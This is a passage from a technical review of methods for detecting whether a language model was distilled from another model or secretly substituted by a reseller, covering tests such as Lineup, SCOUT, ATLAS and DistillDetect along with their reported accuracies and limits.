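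Desai and colleagues call these errors consistent with reported distillation. Anthropic had accused Moonshot and Zhipu, among others, of distilling Claude. The US agencies' advisory said that Alibaba and MiniMax had distilled GPT-5, and Elon Musk had testified that xAI, the maker of Grok, "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. All three detectors' explanations also noted the same dry wit in texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 as in Claude's, but far less often in texts by earlier Kimi and GLM models. A separate statistical analysis of style found the same shifts.

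The researchers don't claim that this proves distillation. They suggest that a detector that doesn't recognise a model may instead name a laboratory it knows well. Opus 5.5 and Argon attributed 88% and 93% of texts by Kimi K2, an older model, to Claude, although they found far fewer of Claude's traits in those texts than in Kimi K3's. Fable 5.2 was right only 51% of the time when it answered "Anthropic" and 39% of the time when it answered "OpenAI". The detectors were probably also trained on much more text from the three largest laboratories.

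The match with public accusations is also weaker support than it looks. Anthropic has accused Alibaba and MiniMax of distilling Claude, so the detectors would also have matched a public accusation if they had attributed those companies' texts to Claude instead of GPT.

Reading one text at a time separates Claude from GPT almost perfectly, but it fails in the case that matters most here, because it would have accepted nearly all of Kimi K3's texts as Claude's. A test on several hundred answers from each model has a better chance of telling Claude from Kimi K3, because it adds up differences too small to detect in a single text.

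### When the conversation changes the style

Tian (2026) showed in *Contagious Fingerprints* that a model's style also depends on the conversation, whereas the tests so far treat it as fixed. He studied a reseller that sends the first four turns of a conversation to the advertised model and the rest to a cheaper one. Later turns cost more because the customer's software resends the whole conversation with every request. In his eight-turn conversations, switching after the fourth turn cut the bill by 52 to 61%.

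The switch also made the substitute harder to detect. Tian trained a classifier to recognise models by their writing and measured how often it flagged replies that did not come from Claude Sonnet 5.5. It flagged DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 97% of the time in DeepSeek's own conversations and 72% of the time when DeepSeek had taken over one of Sonnet's. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model from the same company as Sonnet, the rate fell from 87% to 54%.

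The substitutes were imitating the style of the earlier turns. When another model restated those turns in its own words, much of the effect disappeared. When Tian had them rewritten in a third model's style, the substitute's replies became more like that model's. Copying whole phrases doesn't explain this, because only 1.3% of DeepSeek's eight-word sequences appeared in the earlier conversation.

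A suspected imitation that is continuing a conversation written partly by Claude may sound like Claude even if it was never trained on Claude's answers. Evidence of a lasting resemblance therefore has to come from conversations that contain none of the alleged teacher's text.

Long conversations also caused false positives. For each of nine models, Tian compared answers from late in the model's own conversations with its answers in new ones. The MMD test wrongly flagged the genuine model as different in 55 to 100% of trials, depending on the model, compared with 1 to 11% when both sets of answers came from new conversations. When asked for a random digit, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, chose 3 in 94% of new conversations but 7 in 77% of long ones.

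Tian's remedy, called Lineup, gives the reference the same history as the suspect. At each turn under audit, the auditor sends the full conversation to the official model several times and scores every reply for how much it resembles the official model's writing. The service's reply then gets a rank:

u = (number of official replies that score lower + V × (number tied + 1)) / (m + 1)

Here m is the number of official replies and V is a random number between 0 and 1. If the service runs the official model, its reply is one more draw from that model, so u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. This holds for any scoring method, although a poor one will catch fewer substitutes.

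With four official replies and no ties, a reply that scores below all of them gets a u of at most 0.2. An honest service's reply scores that low at one turn in five, so a single turn is weak evidence, but this happens at four turns in a row only once in 625 times. The auditor combines the turns by adding up −2 ln u. If u were 0.1 at each of four turns, the total would be 18.4, above the 15.5 that an honest service exceeds in 5% of four-turn audits.

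Tian tested Lineup on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol with six pairings of advertised model and substitute. Lineup wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest sessions and caught 81% of the substitutions when it used four official replies at each of four turns. Each audit needed 16 extra requests, which cost about $0.45 for Sonnet.

Lineup's advantage over simpler methods depends on what data the auditor has. When Tian set a fixed threshold on the same scores using honest sessions collected at the same time and with the same settings, the threshold caught 77%, against 82% for Lineup. Auditors rarely have such sessions.

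Lineup also needs access to the official model at nearly the same time as the audited replies are collected. In an earlier run, Tian collected the official replies two to four days after the audited ones, and the test wrongly flagged 3 of 24 honest sessions. A service that knows the scoring method can partly evade it. In a trial on open models, detection fell from 90% to 78% when the service generated eight replies from the substitute and returned the one that looked most like the advertised model.

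### A difference does not reveal an origin

A positive result from a well-calibrated difference test means that the suspect model differs from the original as its owner currently serves it. The suspect could be a student of the original, an unrelated model, or the original itself after quantization or with different hidden instructions. The p-value can be equally small in all these cases.

The size of the difference doesn't settle the question either. Gao and colleagues measured the MMD between all 13 of their models and found that models from one family were usually close together, which they attribute to shared training data. A small MMD may therefore reflect similar training data without any distillation. Models from the same company can also be far apart, as some of OpenAI's were, including a preview of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

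A developer accused of distillation could truthfully present a test that detects a difference between the two models' outputs as proof that its model is not the accuser's. That would rebut a charge of reselling the accuser's model or copying its weights unchanged, but not a charge of training on its outputs, because a student is a different model from its teacher.

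## Does writing style reveal the teacher?

An investigator who has only a suspect model's text has to look for signs of its teacher in how it writes. Models do have distinct styles. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that was right 97.1% of the time about which of five chatbots had written a text, mainly because each chatbot favours different words. In *Beyond "AI Language"*, Rudnicka (2026) counted contractions such as "don't" in texts by six current models and found rates from about 1,200 to more than 30,000 per million words. But style can reveal the teacher only if the student picks up enough of the teacher's style to be recognisable.

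### Why direct comparison fails

The obvious test is to send the suspect and every candidate teacher the same prompts and see which teacher's answers are most like the suspect's. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Who Taught You That?* on students with known teachers. Each student was GPT-2, a small model from 2019, trained on answers from one of five open models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral and Gemma2-9B. The tasks were summarising texts, answering multiple-choice questions with reasoning, and following general instructions.

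One study measured how closely two texts resemble each other by the words they share and by BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meaning. On elementary science questions, the student of Llama3-8B scored 0.54 for shared words with its teacher, lower than the 0.56 it scored with both Llama3-70B and Mixtral. On news summaries, the student's shared-word score was highest with its real teacher, at 0.71 against 0.60 for the runner-up. Overall, a classifier that used only similarity had an AUC of about 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

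One likely reason is that different models' answers to the same question share most of their content. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) measured how much this shared content hides the differences between models. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trained a classifier to tell models from eight families apart. The classifier was right 66% of the time. Accuracy rose to 84% when they subtracted from each embedding the average for all eight models' answers to the same prompt.

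A student also keeps or develops a style of its own. Modarres and colleagues trained classifiers to tell three students from their teachers by a single answer. The classifiers were right 75% of the time for a Llama pair, 78% for a Gemma pair and 99.6% for a Mistral pair, compared with 50% for guessing. The Llama student was easier to tell from its teacher than any two ordinary Llama models were from each other. A student's text therefore may not look much like its teacher's, and a test has to rely on the particular habits that the student picked up from the teacher.

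Wadhwa and colleagues also computed each candidate teacher's perplexity on the students' answers, but this did not reliably identify the teacher either. Perplexity is lower when a model assigns text higher probability, so a teacher might be expected to have low perplexity on its own student's text. Yet Gemma2-9B, for example, had a much higher perplexity on film-review summaries by its own student.

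### Sequences of parts of speech

Wadhwa and colleagues had more success when they looked at grammar instead of words. A program called a tagger labels each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on, and the investigator keeps only the labels. "Step 1: Define the" and "Step 2: Recall the" then both become noun, number, colon, verb, determiner. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) introduced the name "template" for a sequence of labels that recurs at least a chosen number of times in a body of text. Because templates contain no words, the same template can appear in answers on different subjects.

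They took the 50 most common four-label templates in the five teachers' answers and recorded which ones each answer contained. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to predict the teacher from these records, and tested it on the students' answers. The table shows its accuracy on 1,000 answers per task. The comparison column shows the accuracy of a classifier that used phrases of one to four words. Guessing would give 20%.

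| Task | Phrases | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 58% | 60% |
| Medical summaries | 68% | 71% |
| Film-review summaries | 44% | 54% |
| Commonsense questions | 56% | 69% |
| Elementary science questions | 48% | 51% |
| Physical reasoning questions | 50% | 59% |
| General instructions | 56% | 55% |

Templates did better on six of the seven tasks, sometimes by a small margin. An accuracy of 51 to 71% is well above chance, but Wadhwa and colleagues call its practical meaning unclear. Combining many answers would help if the mistakes were scattered evenly among the wrong teachers, but not if the classifier kept confusing the same two. GPT-2 is far weaker than the students in current disputes, so these figures may understate how much of its teacher's style a modern student picks up. A more basic problem is that the classifier always names one of the five teachers, even if the student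 learned from a sixth.

### SCOUT

Jang and colleagues' method, SCOUT, builds on templates and can abstain. It needs the suspect and every candidate to answer the same prompts, usually 200.

SCOUT keeps the first 2,000 characters of each answer, labels each word and punctuation mark, and counts every sequence of three, four or five labels. It then averages each candidate's counts over all prompts to produce a profile. A single answer shows only some of a model's habits, but the average over 200 answers shows most of the common ones.

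SCOUT next removes patterns that all the candidates use about equally. For each pattern, it calculates what share of each candidate's profile the pattern makes up, then divides the standard deviation of these shares by their mean. If a pattern makes up 0.9%, 1.0%, 1.0% and 1.1% of four candidates' profiles, the ratio is about 0.07, and the pattern does little to identify which candidate wrote the text. If the shares are 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.1% and 2.0%, the ratio is about 1.4. SCOUT drops the 15% of patterns with the lowest ratios.

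It then measures the distance from each of the suspect's answers to each profile:

δᵢ(S, T) = 1 − cos(suspect S's answer to prompt i, profile of candidate T)

The cosine depends on the proportions of the patterns, not their total number, so a long answer and a short one with the same mix get the same distance.

The raw distance can mislead, because some candidates write in a middling style that every model resembles. SCOUT corrects for this by treating the other candidates as if they were suspects too. For each prompt, it computes μᵢ(T), the average distance from the other candidates' answers to T's profile, and subtracts it. The centred score is

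C(S, T) = average over prompts i of [δᵢ(S, T) − μᵢ(T)]

A negative score means that the suspect is closer to T than the other candidates usually are. The distances to some profiles also vary more than others, so the same score can be remarkable for one candidate and ordinary for another. SCOUT therefore divides by σ(T), the standard deviation of all the other candidates' distances to T:

Z(S, T) = C(S, T) / σ(T)

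The candidate with the lowest Z is the provisional answer. The gap is

G(S) = second-lowest Z − lowest Z

and SCOUT accepts the answer only if the gap reaches a threshold that the investigator has set using students with known teachers. Otherwise it abstains.

In an invented example with three candidate teachers, A, B and C, the true teacher is B. A writes in a plain style that lies between the styles of B and C.

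| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect's average distance | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Other candidates' average distance | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Centred score | −0.07 | −0.14 | +0.04 |
| Standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Scaled score | −0.7 | −1.0 | +0.3 |

The suspect is closest to A by raw distance, at 0.34, but the other candidates are also close to A, at 0.41 on average, so this is only slightly unusual. The other candidates average 0.50 from B, so the suspect's distance of 0.36 from B is more unusual, and B has the lowest score after centring and after scaling. The gap is −0.7 − (−1.0) = 0.3, so SCOUT would name B with a threshold of 0.2 and abstain with a threshold of 0.5.

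### What the patterns look like

The signatures in Jang and colleagues' data are often easy to see. In one of their prompts, Ava has 18 vases of nine flowers, a third of the vases have three wilted flowers each, and the task is to find how many flowers are still fresh. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answers under headings, "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, each followed by an instruction such as "Calculate". Qwen-3-8B works through the problem conversationally and keeps writing "let me". GPT-OSS-120B, one of OpenAI's open models, drops words, as in "Thus answer: 144 fresh flowers."

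All ten of Llama's most distinctive patterns come from variants of the step heading, and all ten of Qwen's come from "let me". Small models trained on these teachers picked up the same habits. On questions outside their training data, Llama's students wrote "Step 2" headings and Qwen's wrote "First, let me". The tagger makes mistakes, such as labelling the verb in "Compute b" as a proper noun, but a consistent mistake still produces a recognisable pattern.

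Because headings are so prominent, Jang and colleagues removed the symbols that format headings and mathematics, then listed each teacher's ten most distinctive patterns again. Nine of Qwen's ten stayed the same, as did five or six of GPT-OSS's. None of Llama's did, because they had included the heading symbols, but phrases such as "Step 1: Define" remained and formed new patterns. Across 24 combinations of text length, position in the answer and formatting, all 19 students trained on mathematics were still closer to their teacher, relative to the other candidates, than their base models were.

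The start of an answer was the most useful part for identifying the teacher. Using only the first 500 characters, with formatting standardised, SCOUT measured a shift towards the teacher 91.5% as large as the shift it measured using the first 2,000 unaltered characters. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that sentences traceable to the teacher cluster near the beginning.

### Tests on students with known teachers

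Jang and colleagues used three teachers in their main evaluation: GPT-OSS-120B, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen-3-8B. They added a fourth candidate, Gemma-3-27B-it, that had taught none of the students. The mathematics students follow a design by Rawat and colleagues, who mostly chose models from different American companies because legal constraints limit how much those companies distil one another's models. Rawat and colleagues included Qwen for variety, although they could not rule out that it had learned from another model earlier.

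The researchers trained 24 students, one for each combination of four small base models, three teachers and two sets of training questions. Each student trained on 1,000 of its teacher's answers. They kept the 19 students that improved on their base models, because there would be little point in accusing a model of distillation if it had learned nothing from it. They also trained a second group of 24 for everyday conversation, with 937 answers per student, and again 19 improved.

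SCOUT counted a student as traced only if it named the right teacher on two separate sets of prompts, each time with a gap that was statistically significant and above the threshold. The researchers then repeated the test without the true teacher in the pool, and ran the other text-only methods on the same students. Two of these methods were language models, Mistral Medium 3.1 and Solar Pro 4, which read the answers and judged whose style was closest.

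| Method | Maths students traced (of 19) | Accused after deletion | Conversation students traced (of 19) | Accused after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template classifier | 14 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Mistral as judge | 15 | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| Solar as judge | 15 | 4 | 15 | 5 |
| SCOUT, raw distance only | 17 | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| SCOUT, complete | 18 | 0 | 15 | 0 |

A thousand answers were enough to leave a readable signature, though real disputes involve far more. But even with a threshold for abstaining, the template classifier named a wrong teacher for 11 of the 19 mathematics students when the true teacher was removed from the candidates.

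Calibration improved on the raw distance only slightly in mathematics, but more in conversation. In mathematics, counting and filtering with the raw distance traced 17 students without a false accusation, and calibration added one more. Centring without scaling traced 16. In conversation, calibration added three students and removed both false accusations. Answers to mathematics problems have conspicuous formats, such as Llama's step headings. The differences in ordinary conversation are probably smaller, and a candidate's general closeness to all the models can outweigh them.

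Results were similar in a third group of larger students, whose base models had 7 to 8 billion parameters. SCOUT traced 18 of the 21 students and flagged none after deletion.

### Settings that an investigator would have to choose

The figures above depend on the gap threshold. To count traced students, Jang and colleagues set it using students with other base models, including students of the same teacher. An investigator in a real dispute is unlikely to have many confirmed students of the audited teacher, so the researchers also set the threshold without any of that teacher's students and counted how often SCOUT was right to accept or abstain on a single set of prompts. On mathematics, correct decisions fell from 74 of 76 to 58 of 76. On conversation they stayed about the same, at 68 and 69.

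The ill-fitting threshold on mathematics led to wrong decisions on single sets of prompts, but no student was falsely accused in either version, because an accusation requires both sets to agree.

The results are more sensitive to the share of patterns dropped. Without filtering, SCOUT traced all 19 mathematics students but only 8 of the conversation students. Dropping 10% or 15% produced no false accusations in any group. At 25%, SCOUT falsely accused 13 of the 19 mathematics students after deletion, and all 19 when the threshold came from students of other teachers. At 50%, the false accusations on mathematics disappeared.

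SCOUT's clean record warrants caution because the safe range is narrow and the researchers found it using students whose teachers they knew. An investigator with a different pool of candidates would have different patterns to filter, and would need new students with known teachers to test whether 15% was still safe.

### Could length or temperature explain the result?

A test of grammar could in principle be detecting differences in answer length instead. The teachers' typical answers to the mathematics prompts differed in length by a factor of 3.3. Cutting every answer to 2,000 characters reduced that factor to 1.08. Jang and colleagues also tried to identify the teachers from length alone. Counting characters worked for every student of GPT-OSS, but for none of Qwen's and 14% of Llama's. Counting words or lines did better for some teachers and worse for others. SCOUT gave the right teacher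 the lowest score for all 19 students.

Each teacher had written its answers at its own default settings, so the students might also have picked up the effects of sampling temperature instead of the teacher's style. To test this, the researchers regenerated the training answers at a temperature of 0.7 for all three teachers and trained new students. All 19 moved further towards their true teacher than towards any other candidate, and the average movement fell only from 0.167 to 0.163.

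To test whether chance could explain this, they shuffled the teachers' names among comparable students in all 15,552 possible ways. The true arrangement gave the largest average movement, for a p-value of 1/15,552, or about 0.00006. They also trained students on GPT-OSS answers at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. Changing the temperature moved the measured closeness to the teacher by 0.014 on average, compared with a difference of 0.193 between teachers.

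These controls make it likely that SCOUT measures the teachers' style. But they cover only ordinary variation, and Jang and colleagues leave deliberate attempts by developers to evade the test for future work.

A developer could try to hide the teacher's style by paraphrasing its answers before training on them. Modarres and colleagues had another language model paraphrase answers from eight model families. Their classifier's accuracy at identifying the family fell from 81% to 72%, and to 56% when they also trimmed the text and removed formatting, capitals and punctuation. Guessing would give 12.5%, so a good deal of each model's style survived. The classifier was identifying which family wrote a text, not which teacher a student had learned from, but a student trained on paraphrased answers would probably pick up a weaker version of its teacher's style mixed with the paraphraser's.

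Accuracy also depends on the prompt. In the same study, a classifier trained on other sets of prompts identified the model for 95% of answers that gave advice or made an argument and 88% of creative ones. Accuracy fell to 36% for rewriting a given text and 39% for combining several sources, because those prompts determine much of the wording. An investigator who relies on style should use open-ended prompts.

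### Naming a family of models

Another text-only test, ATLAS, identifies the teacher's family, such as GPT or Claude, rather than the exact model. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the weights of an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, fixed and trained a small add-on for each family to make that family's text more probable. The open model with an add-on served as a rough stand-in for a closed model whose probabilities they could not see.

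To score a text, ATLAS computes how much each add-on raises the text's average log-probability over the unmodified model. It then subtracts the average gain on 3,994 texts by Mistral and Llama models and divides by the standard deviation. This correction has the same purpose as SCOUT's but uses outside models instead of the other candidates. ATLAS assigns the text to the family with the highest score. If no add-on does better than the unmodified model, ATLAS also records the text as rejected.

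Ko and colleagues tested this on six public student models whose developers name the teacher, two each for GPT, Claude and Gemini. For each student, their method attributed the largest share of its texts to the teacher's family. The table shows two of these students, five commercial models with no established teacher, and two models with no reported distillation from the three families.

| Model | GPT | Claude | Gemini | Rejected |
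|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained on GPT-5.2 | 93.6% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.6% | 6.1% | 63.3% | 1.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 14.8% | 85.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.2% | 84.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo | 6.2% | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 56.4% | 43.6% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90.6% | 9.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Granite 3.0 8B | 37.7% | 18.7% | 43.7% | 74.6% |
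| Falcon3 7B | 40.6% | 23.2% | 36.2% | 68.2% |

The first two rows are useful because ATLAS separated the students by teacher even though they share a base model. The rejection rates also look encouraging. ATLAS rejected most texts by Falcon3 and Granite, the two models at the bottom, and almost none by the commercial models. But those are only two models, both older and smaller than the commercial ones, and the low rejection rates may partly reflect a writing style that recent models share.

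Ko and colleagues describe the commercial results as resemblance, not as proof of a teacher, and their own benchmark results support that caution. They trained the add-ons on the oldest version they had collected from each model family. In a test with five families, ATLAS correctly identified 99.7% of texts by those versions but only 84.3% of texts by newer ones. It attributed 32.5% of texts by newer Gemini models and 13.7% of texts by newer GPT models to Claude. When the texts also covered new subjects, those shares rose to 52.5% and 24.2%. ATLAS thus mistook Google and OpenAI models for Claude simply because they were newer than its training data, and the same effect could account for some of the resemblance between Claude and recent Chinese models.

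The method also had only three families to choose from: Claude, GPT and Gemini. A model can be closer to Claude than to the other two and still have a recognisable style of its own. In the study by Desai and colleagues, for example, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed most texts by Kimi K2.6 to Moonshot.

### Resemblance that calibration cannot remove

SCOUT subtracts whatever makes a candidate close to models in general. Jang and colleagues show mathematically that this kind of correction cannot, in general, remove closeness that exists only between one suspect and one candidate. A shared model family could produce such closeness. For example, a model built on a small Llama model may write somewhat like a large Llama model without having trained on the large model's answers.

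In the controlled tests, the Gemma candidate belonged to the same family as one of the base models, and SCOUT did not falsely accuse any student. But those candidate pools were small, and SCOUT usually fails to single out the true teacher when the pool also contains that teacher's other students. It did better with models that other developers had trained further after distillation, tracing all 12 public descendants of R1's students to R1.

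SCOUT measures the suspect model's current writing style, which includes what it inherited from its base model and anything it picked up through distillation. An investigator can separate the two only by knowing how the model wrote before distillation.

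## Does comparing the suspect with a model that never saw the teacher settle it?

Researchers studying image classifiers were the first to compare suspects with models that had never seen the original. They wanted to find out whether someone had copied a classifier or its training data.

### Dataset inference

Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021), in *Dataset Inference*, considered an owner who has trained a classifier on private images and suspects a rival of copying it. The rival may have stolen the images, taken the weights, or sent the classifier other images and trained on the labels that came back. Maini and colleagues argued that in every case the copy contains some information about the private images, because the original learned from them. The owner still has those images and can check whether the suspect model responds differently to them than to images the owner never used.

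Training tends to push the boundaries between labels away from the training images, so a classifier's label for a training image is harder to change. The owner can measure this without seeing inside the suspect, using a procedure called Blind Walk. It adds noise to an image, step by step in a random direction, until the suspect's label changes, and repeats this 30 times per image with different kinds of noise. The owner trains a small network to recognise the distances typical of private images, applies it to the suspect's distances, and tests whether the average result differs between private and public images.

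The difference for a single image is tiny, so the method pools many. In a simplified linear model, the probability of correctly deciding whether one image was in the training set is

Φ(√(D / 2m))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, m is the number of training images and D is the number of features that contain only noise. With 50,000 images and 900 such features, this is barely better than a coin flip. A test that pools all the images is right with probability Φ(√D / (2√2)), which does not depend on m. With the same 900 features, it would be wrong about once in 10²⁶ cases.

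Real classifiers gave less extreme results. Maini and colleagues ran Blind Walk on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, using only ten private images. The p-value was about 10⁻⁴² for the original classifier, about 10⁻⁴ for copies trained on its responses to other images, and 0.675 for an independent control model. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels instead of ten, the p-value for copies made the same way was about 0.1. Training on the original's responses is the closest of these cases to distilling a commercial model, and it was among the hardest to detect. For most kinds of copying, the owner could get the false positive rate below 1% by revealing fewer than 50 private images.

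One control model can show that the test is able to clear an independently trained classifier, but not how often it does. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2022) reports that the version of the test that only queries the suspect produces false positives with high confidence. A thief who has the private images can also evade the test by training the copy to resist small changes to its inputs, though this makes the copy somewhat less accurate.

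### Choosing a teacher from the student's weights

Dataset inference requires the original's training data. Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025) avoided this requirement in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*. Their investigator has the student's weights and can query each candidate teacher, but doesn't know the distillation method or the data.

Without data, the investigator has to invent the test inputs. For classifiers, Shi and colleagues trained a generator to produce images that the student labels with high confidence, because a student and its teacher may share unusual confidence on the same inputs. They sent these images to the student and to every candidate, and scored each candidate by

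score = average over images of 1 / (KL(student‖candidate) + ε)

where KL is the gap between the two sets of label probabilities and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A second version of the score compares the two models' outputs over the whole set of images at once. The candidate with the highest score is the predicted teacher. For models that generate images from text, they used an empty prompt, which these models usually learn to handle in training, and measured how similar the resulting images were.

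The method improved detection accuracy over the best alternative by 59.6% for CIFAR-10 classifiers, 71.2% for ImageNet classifiers, and 20.0% for image generators. But it compares the student only with possible teachers, so it cannot show whether the student would have been just as close to the teacher it picks without distillation. Computing its classifier score also requires the candidates' probabilities, which the owners of closed language models often withhold.

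### Training stand-ins

An investigator who lacks a comparable model that never saw the teacher can train one. Jang and colleagues describe one such method, the Distillation Lineage Inspector (DLI), which Zeng and colleagues published in 2026. DLI checks one suspected teacher, and even in the version that uses only the suspect's text, the investigator must distil stand-in students from that teacher and train a separate auditor to judge the suspect.

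Chen and Du, whose 50 distilled and 50 independent stand-ins appeared earlier, show why a test needs both groups. For each question they fitted one bell curve to the distilled models' results in predicting the teacher's text and another to the independent models' results. If gᵢ is the suspect's result on question i, the evidence from that question is

λᵢ = log [ p(gᵢ | distilled curve) / p(gᵢ | independent curve) ]

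and the test adds up λᵢ over all the questions. An easy question, on which every model does well, contributes almost nothing because the two curves nearly coincide. On a single question, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the independent models' results caught only 8.6% of the distilled models' results, so the clean separation described earlier came from the adding up.

The same test still flagged students trained on paraphrased traces. Their scores dropped when the teacher did the paraphrasing and dropped further when a Mistral model did it, which put them in the gap between the two groups. Training new stand-ins on paraphrased text restored the clear separation.

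This experiment does not show that the test can tell one teacher from another, because the independent stand-ins learned only from reference answers, not from another model's reasoning traces. A student of a different teacher with a similar reasoning style might therefore look as if it had been distilled from the teacher being tested. The approach also takes a lot of compute. Chen and Du trained small add-ons to a 3-billion-parameter model, but matching a frontier model would mean training dozens of far larger ones.

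*Leave It to the Experts* (2025) proposes stand-ins for a different purpose. The investigator trains one model to imitate the suspect and another to imitate the teacher. Both stand-ins are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many internal sub-networks. The method counts similar use of sub-networks by the two stand-ins as evidence of distillation. The stand-ins learn only from the outputs of the suspect and the teacher, so they cannot add evidence, though they may make the evidence in those outputs easier to find.

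### DistillDetect

Rawat and colleagues replace the stand-ins with an earlier version of the suspect. Their method, which Jang and colleagues call DistillDetect, needs a reference checkpoint and the token probabilities of both versions. The investigator sends a set of prompts to each candidate teacher and computes both versions' losses on the answers. The score of candidate T is

score(T) = average over prompts x of [reference's loss on T(x) − student's loss on T(x)]

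where T(x) is the candidate's answer to prompt x. A high score means that the student predicts the candidate's text much better than the earlier version did.

In an invented example with two candidates, A is the true teacher.

| Candidate | Student's loss | Reference's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The score points to A as the teacher. The student's loss on A's answers is 0.33 lower than the reference's, so the student gives a typical token in them about 1.4 times the probability that the reference does. A test based on raw loss would point to B, because the student's loss is lower on B's answers than on A's. But the reference predicts B's answers almost as well as the student does, perhaps because B writes short, conventional solutions.

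In their main experiment, Rawat and colleagues used the 19 small students whose design Jang and colleagues later followed, with the same three teachers and Gemma as a fourth candidate. Raw loss identified the right teacher for only 2 of the 19, fewer than expected from guessing. Measures of shared wording identified it for 8 or 9, and the score identified it for all 19.

The investigator did not need the developer's prompts. Students that had trained on one collection of mathematics questions were tested on another, and the score was still right for all 19 when the test prompts asked for code instead. The researchers also cut every teacher's answers to 2,048 tokens, for both training and testing, so that the typical length of a teacher's answers could not reveal which teacher it was.

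### How little training leaves a trace

Rawat and colleagues saved a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student after every 16 training examples to see how soon the trace appears. At the first save the student was still identical to its reference, because the learning rate had started near zero. After 32 examples the score already identified the right teacher, whether that was GPT-OSS-120B, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct or Qwen-3-8B, and it remained correct for the rest of the training.

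This sensitivity depends on a clean comparison, in which the two versions differed only by a few dozen examples. Between two public releases, a developer may change the training data, the instructions and the way the model reasons, and the score reflects all of those changes.

The choice of reference model also matters. Rawat and colleagues tested students built on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an instruction-trained model. When GPT-OSS was the teacher, instruction-trained references from the Llama family identified it every time, while Llama references without that training never did. Without an instruction-trained reference, the score probably includes the effect of Meta's own instruction training, which favors whichever candidate teacher writes most like Meta's models. The mismatch did no harm when the teacher was a Llama model.

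Unusual instructions to the teacher can also make it harder to identify. The researchers had Llama write its training answers under a special template that changes its style, then tested the four resulting students without giving the method the template. The score identified the right teacher for two of them. It identified the right teacher for three when the researchers first showed each candidate a few of the student's own answers, so that the candidates would answer in a format closer to the student's.

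### The margin and the significance test

One candidate will always have the highest score, even if none of them taught the student, so Rawat and colleagues use two tests.

The simpler test applies when the investigator has named the teacher in advance. It counts how often that candidate has the highest score and compares the count with the one expected by chance, which is a quarter of the total when there are four candidates. For the 19 students, the p-values ranged from 3.5 × 10⁻⁷¹ down to 3.9 × 10⁻¹²¹. The last figure is 0.25²⁰⁰, the probability that the named candidate would have the highest score 200 times out of 200 by chance.

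These p-values rule out luck in the choice of prompts, but not causes other than distillation. A model that never saw any of the four candidates would still be closer to some than to others. If its developer's own data resembled Llama's answers, Llama could be the closest match on every prompt, and the p-value would be just as small.

The stricter test, like SCOUT, accepts the leading candidate only if its lead over the next one, called the margin, reaches a threshold τ. In the example, the margin is 0.33 − 0.05 = 0.28. A significance test then checks whether the margin exceeds τ by more than the variation between prompts could explain. It requires stronger evidence than usual because the investigator has picked the best of several candidates. Suppose τ is 0.067 and A's lead over B varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 200 prompts, the standard error of the average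 lead is 0.5 / √200, or about 0.035, so the margin of 0.28 is about six standard errors above τ. The same teacher must also pass the test on two separate sets of prompts.

### Does one threshold work for every teacher?

The threshold was the weakest part of the method. Rawat and colleagues tested each controlled student on two prompt sets, each with and without the true teacher in the pool, which gave four decisions per student. They found that a threshold of 0.067 was best for the 76 decisions together and got 65 of them right (85.5%). When they applied it unchanged to seven public students of DeepSeek-R1, it got only 15 of 28 right (53.6%), one more than they would have got by always accepting the leading candidate.

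They then reset the threshold in the two ways that Jang and colleagues later used for SCOUT, by leaving out the students of either the base model or the teacher under test. Here, a false detection means that the test named a different teacher when the researchers had deleted the true one.

| True teacher | Students detected | False detections, base model left out | False detections, teacher left out |
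|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| All | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 5 of 19 |

Scores depend much more on the teacher than on the student. Margins are large for students of GPT-OSS and Qwen and small for students of Llama, possibly because GPT-OSS and Qwen write out long reasoning. Rawat and colleagues call this explanation suggestive, since they had only three teachers. A threshold set for the large margins misses Llama's students. Lowering it to catch them lets a substitute pass as the teacher when the real teacher is GPT-OSS or Qwen and is missing from the pool.

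The public students were easier to judge when the threshold was set on other students of the same teacher. The researchers tested each of R1's seven students with a threshold set on the other six, and 26 of the 28 decisions were correct. The test detected six of the seven students and made no false detections after the researchers deleted R1. It missed s1.1-32B, a Qwen model trained on R1's traces. For that model, R1 led on both prompt sets, but its margin on one was 0.105, below the threshold of 0.176.

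The owner of a closed model could distil its own student models to set the threshold, but would have to guess how the suspect's developer did the distillation.

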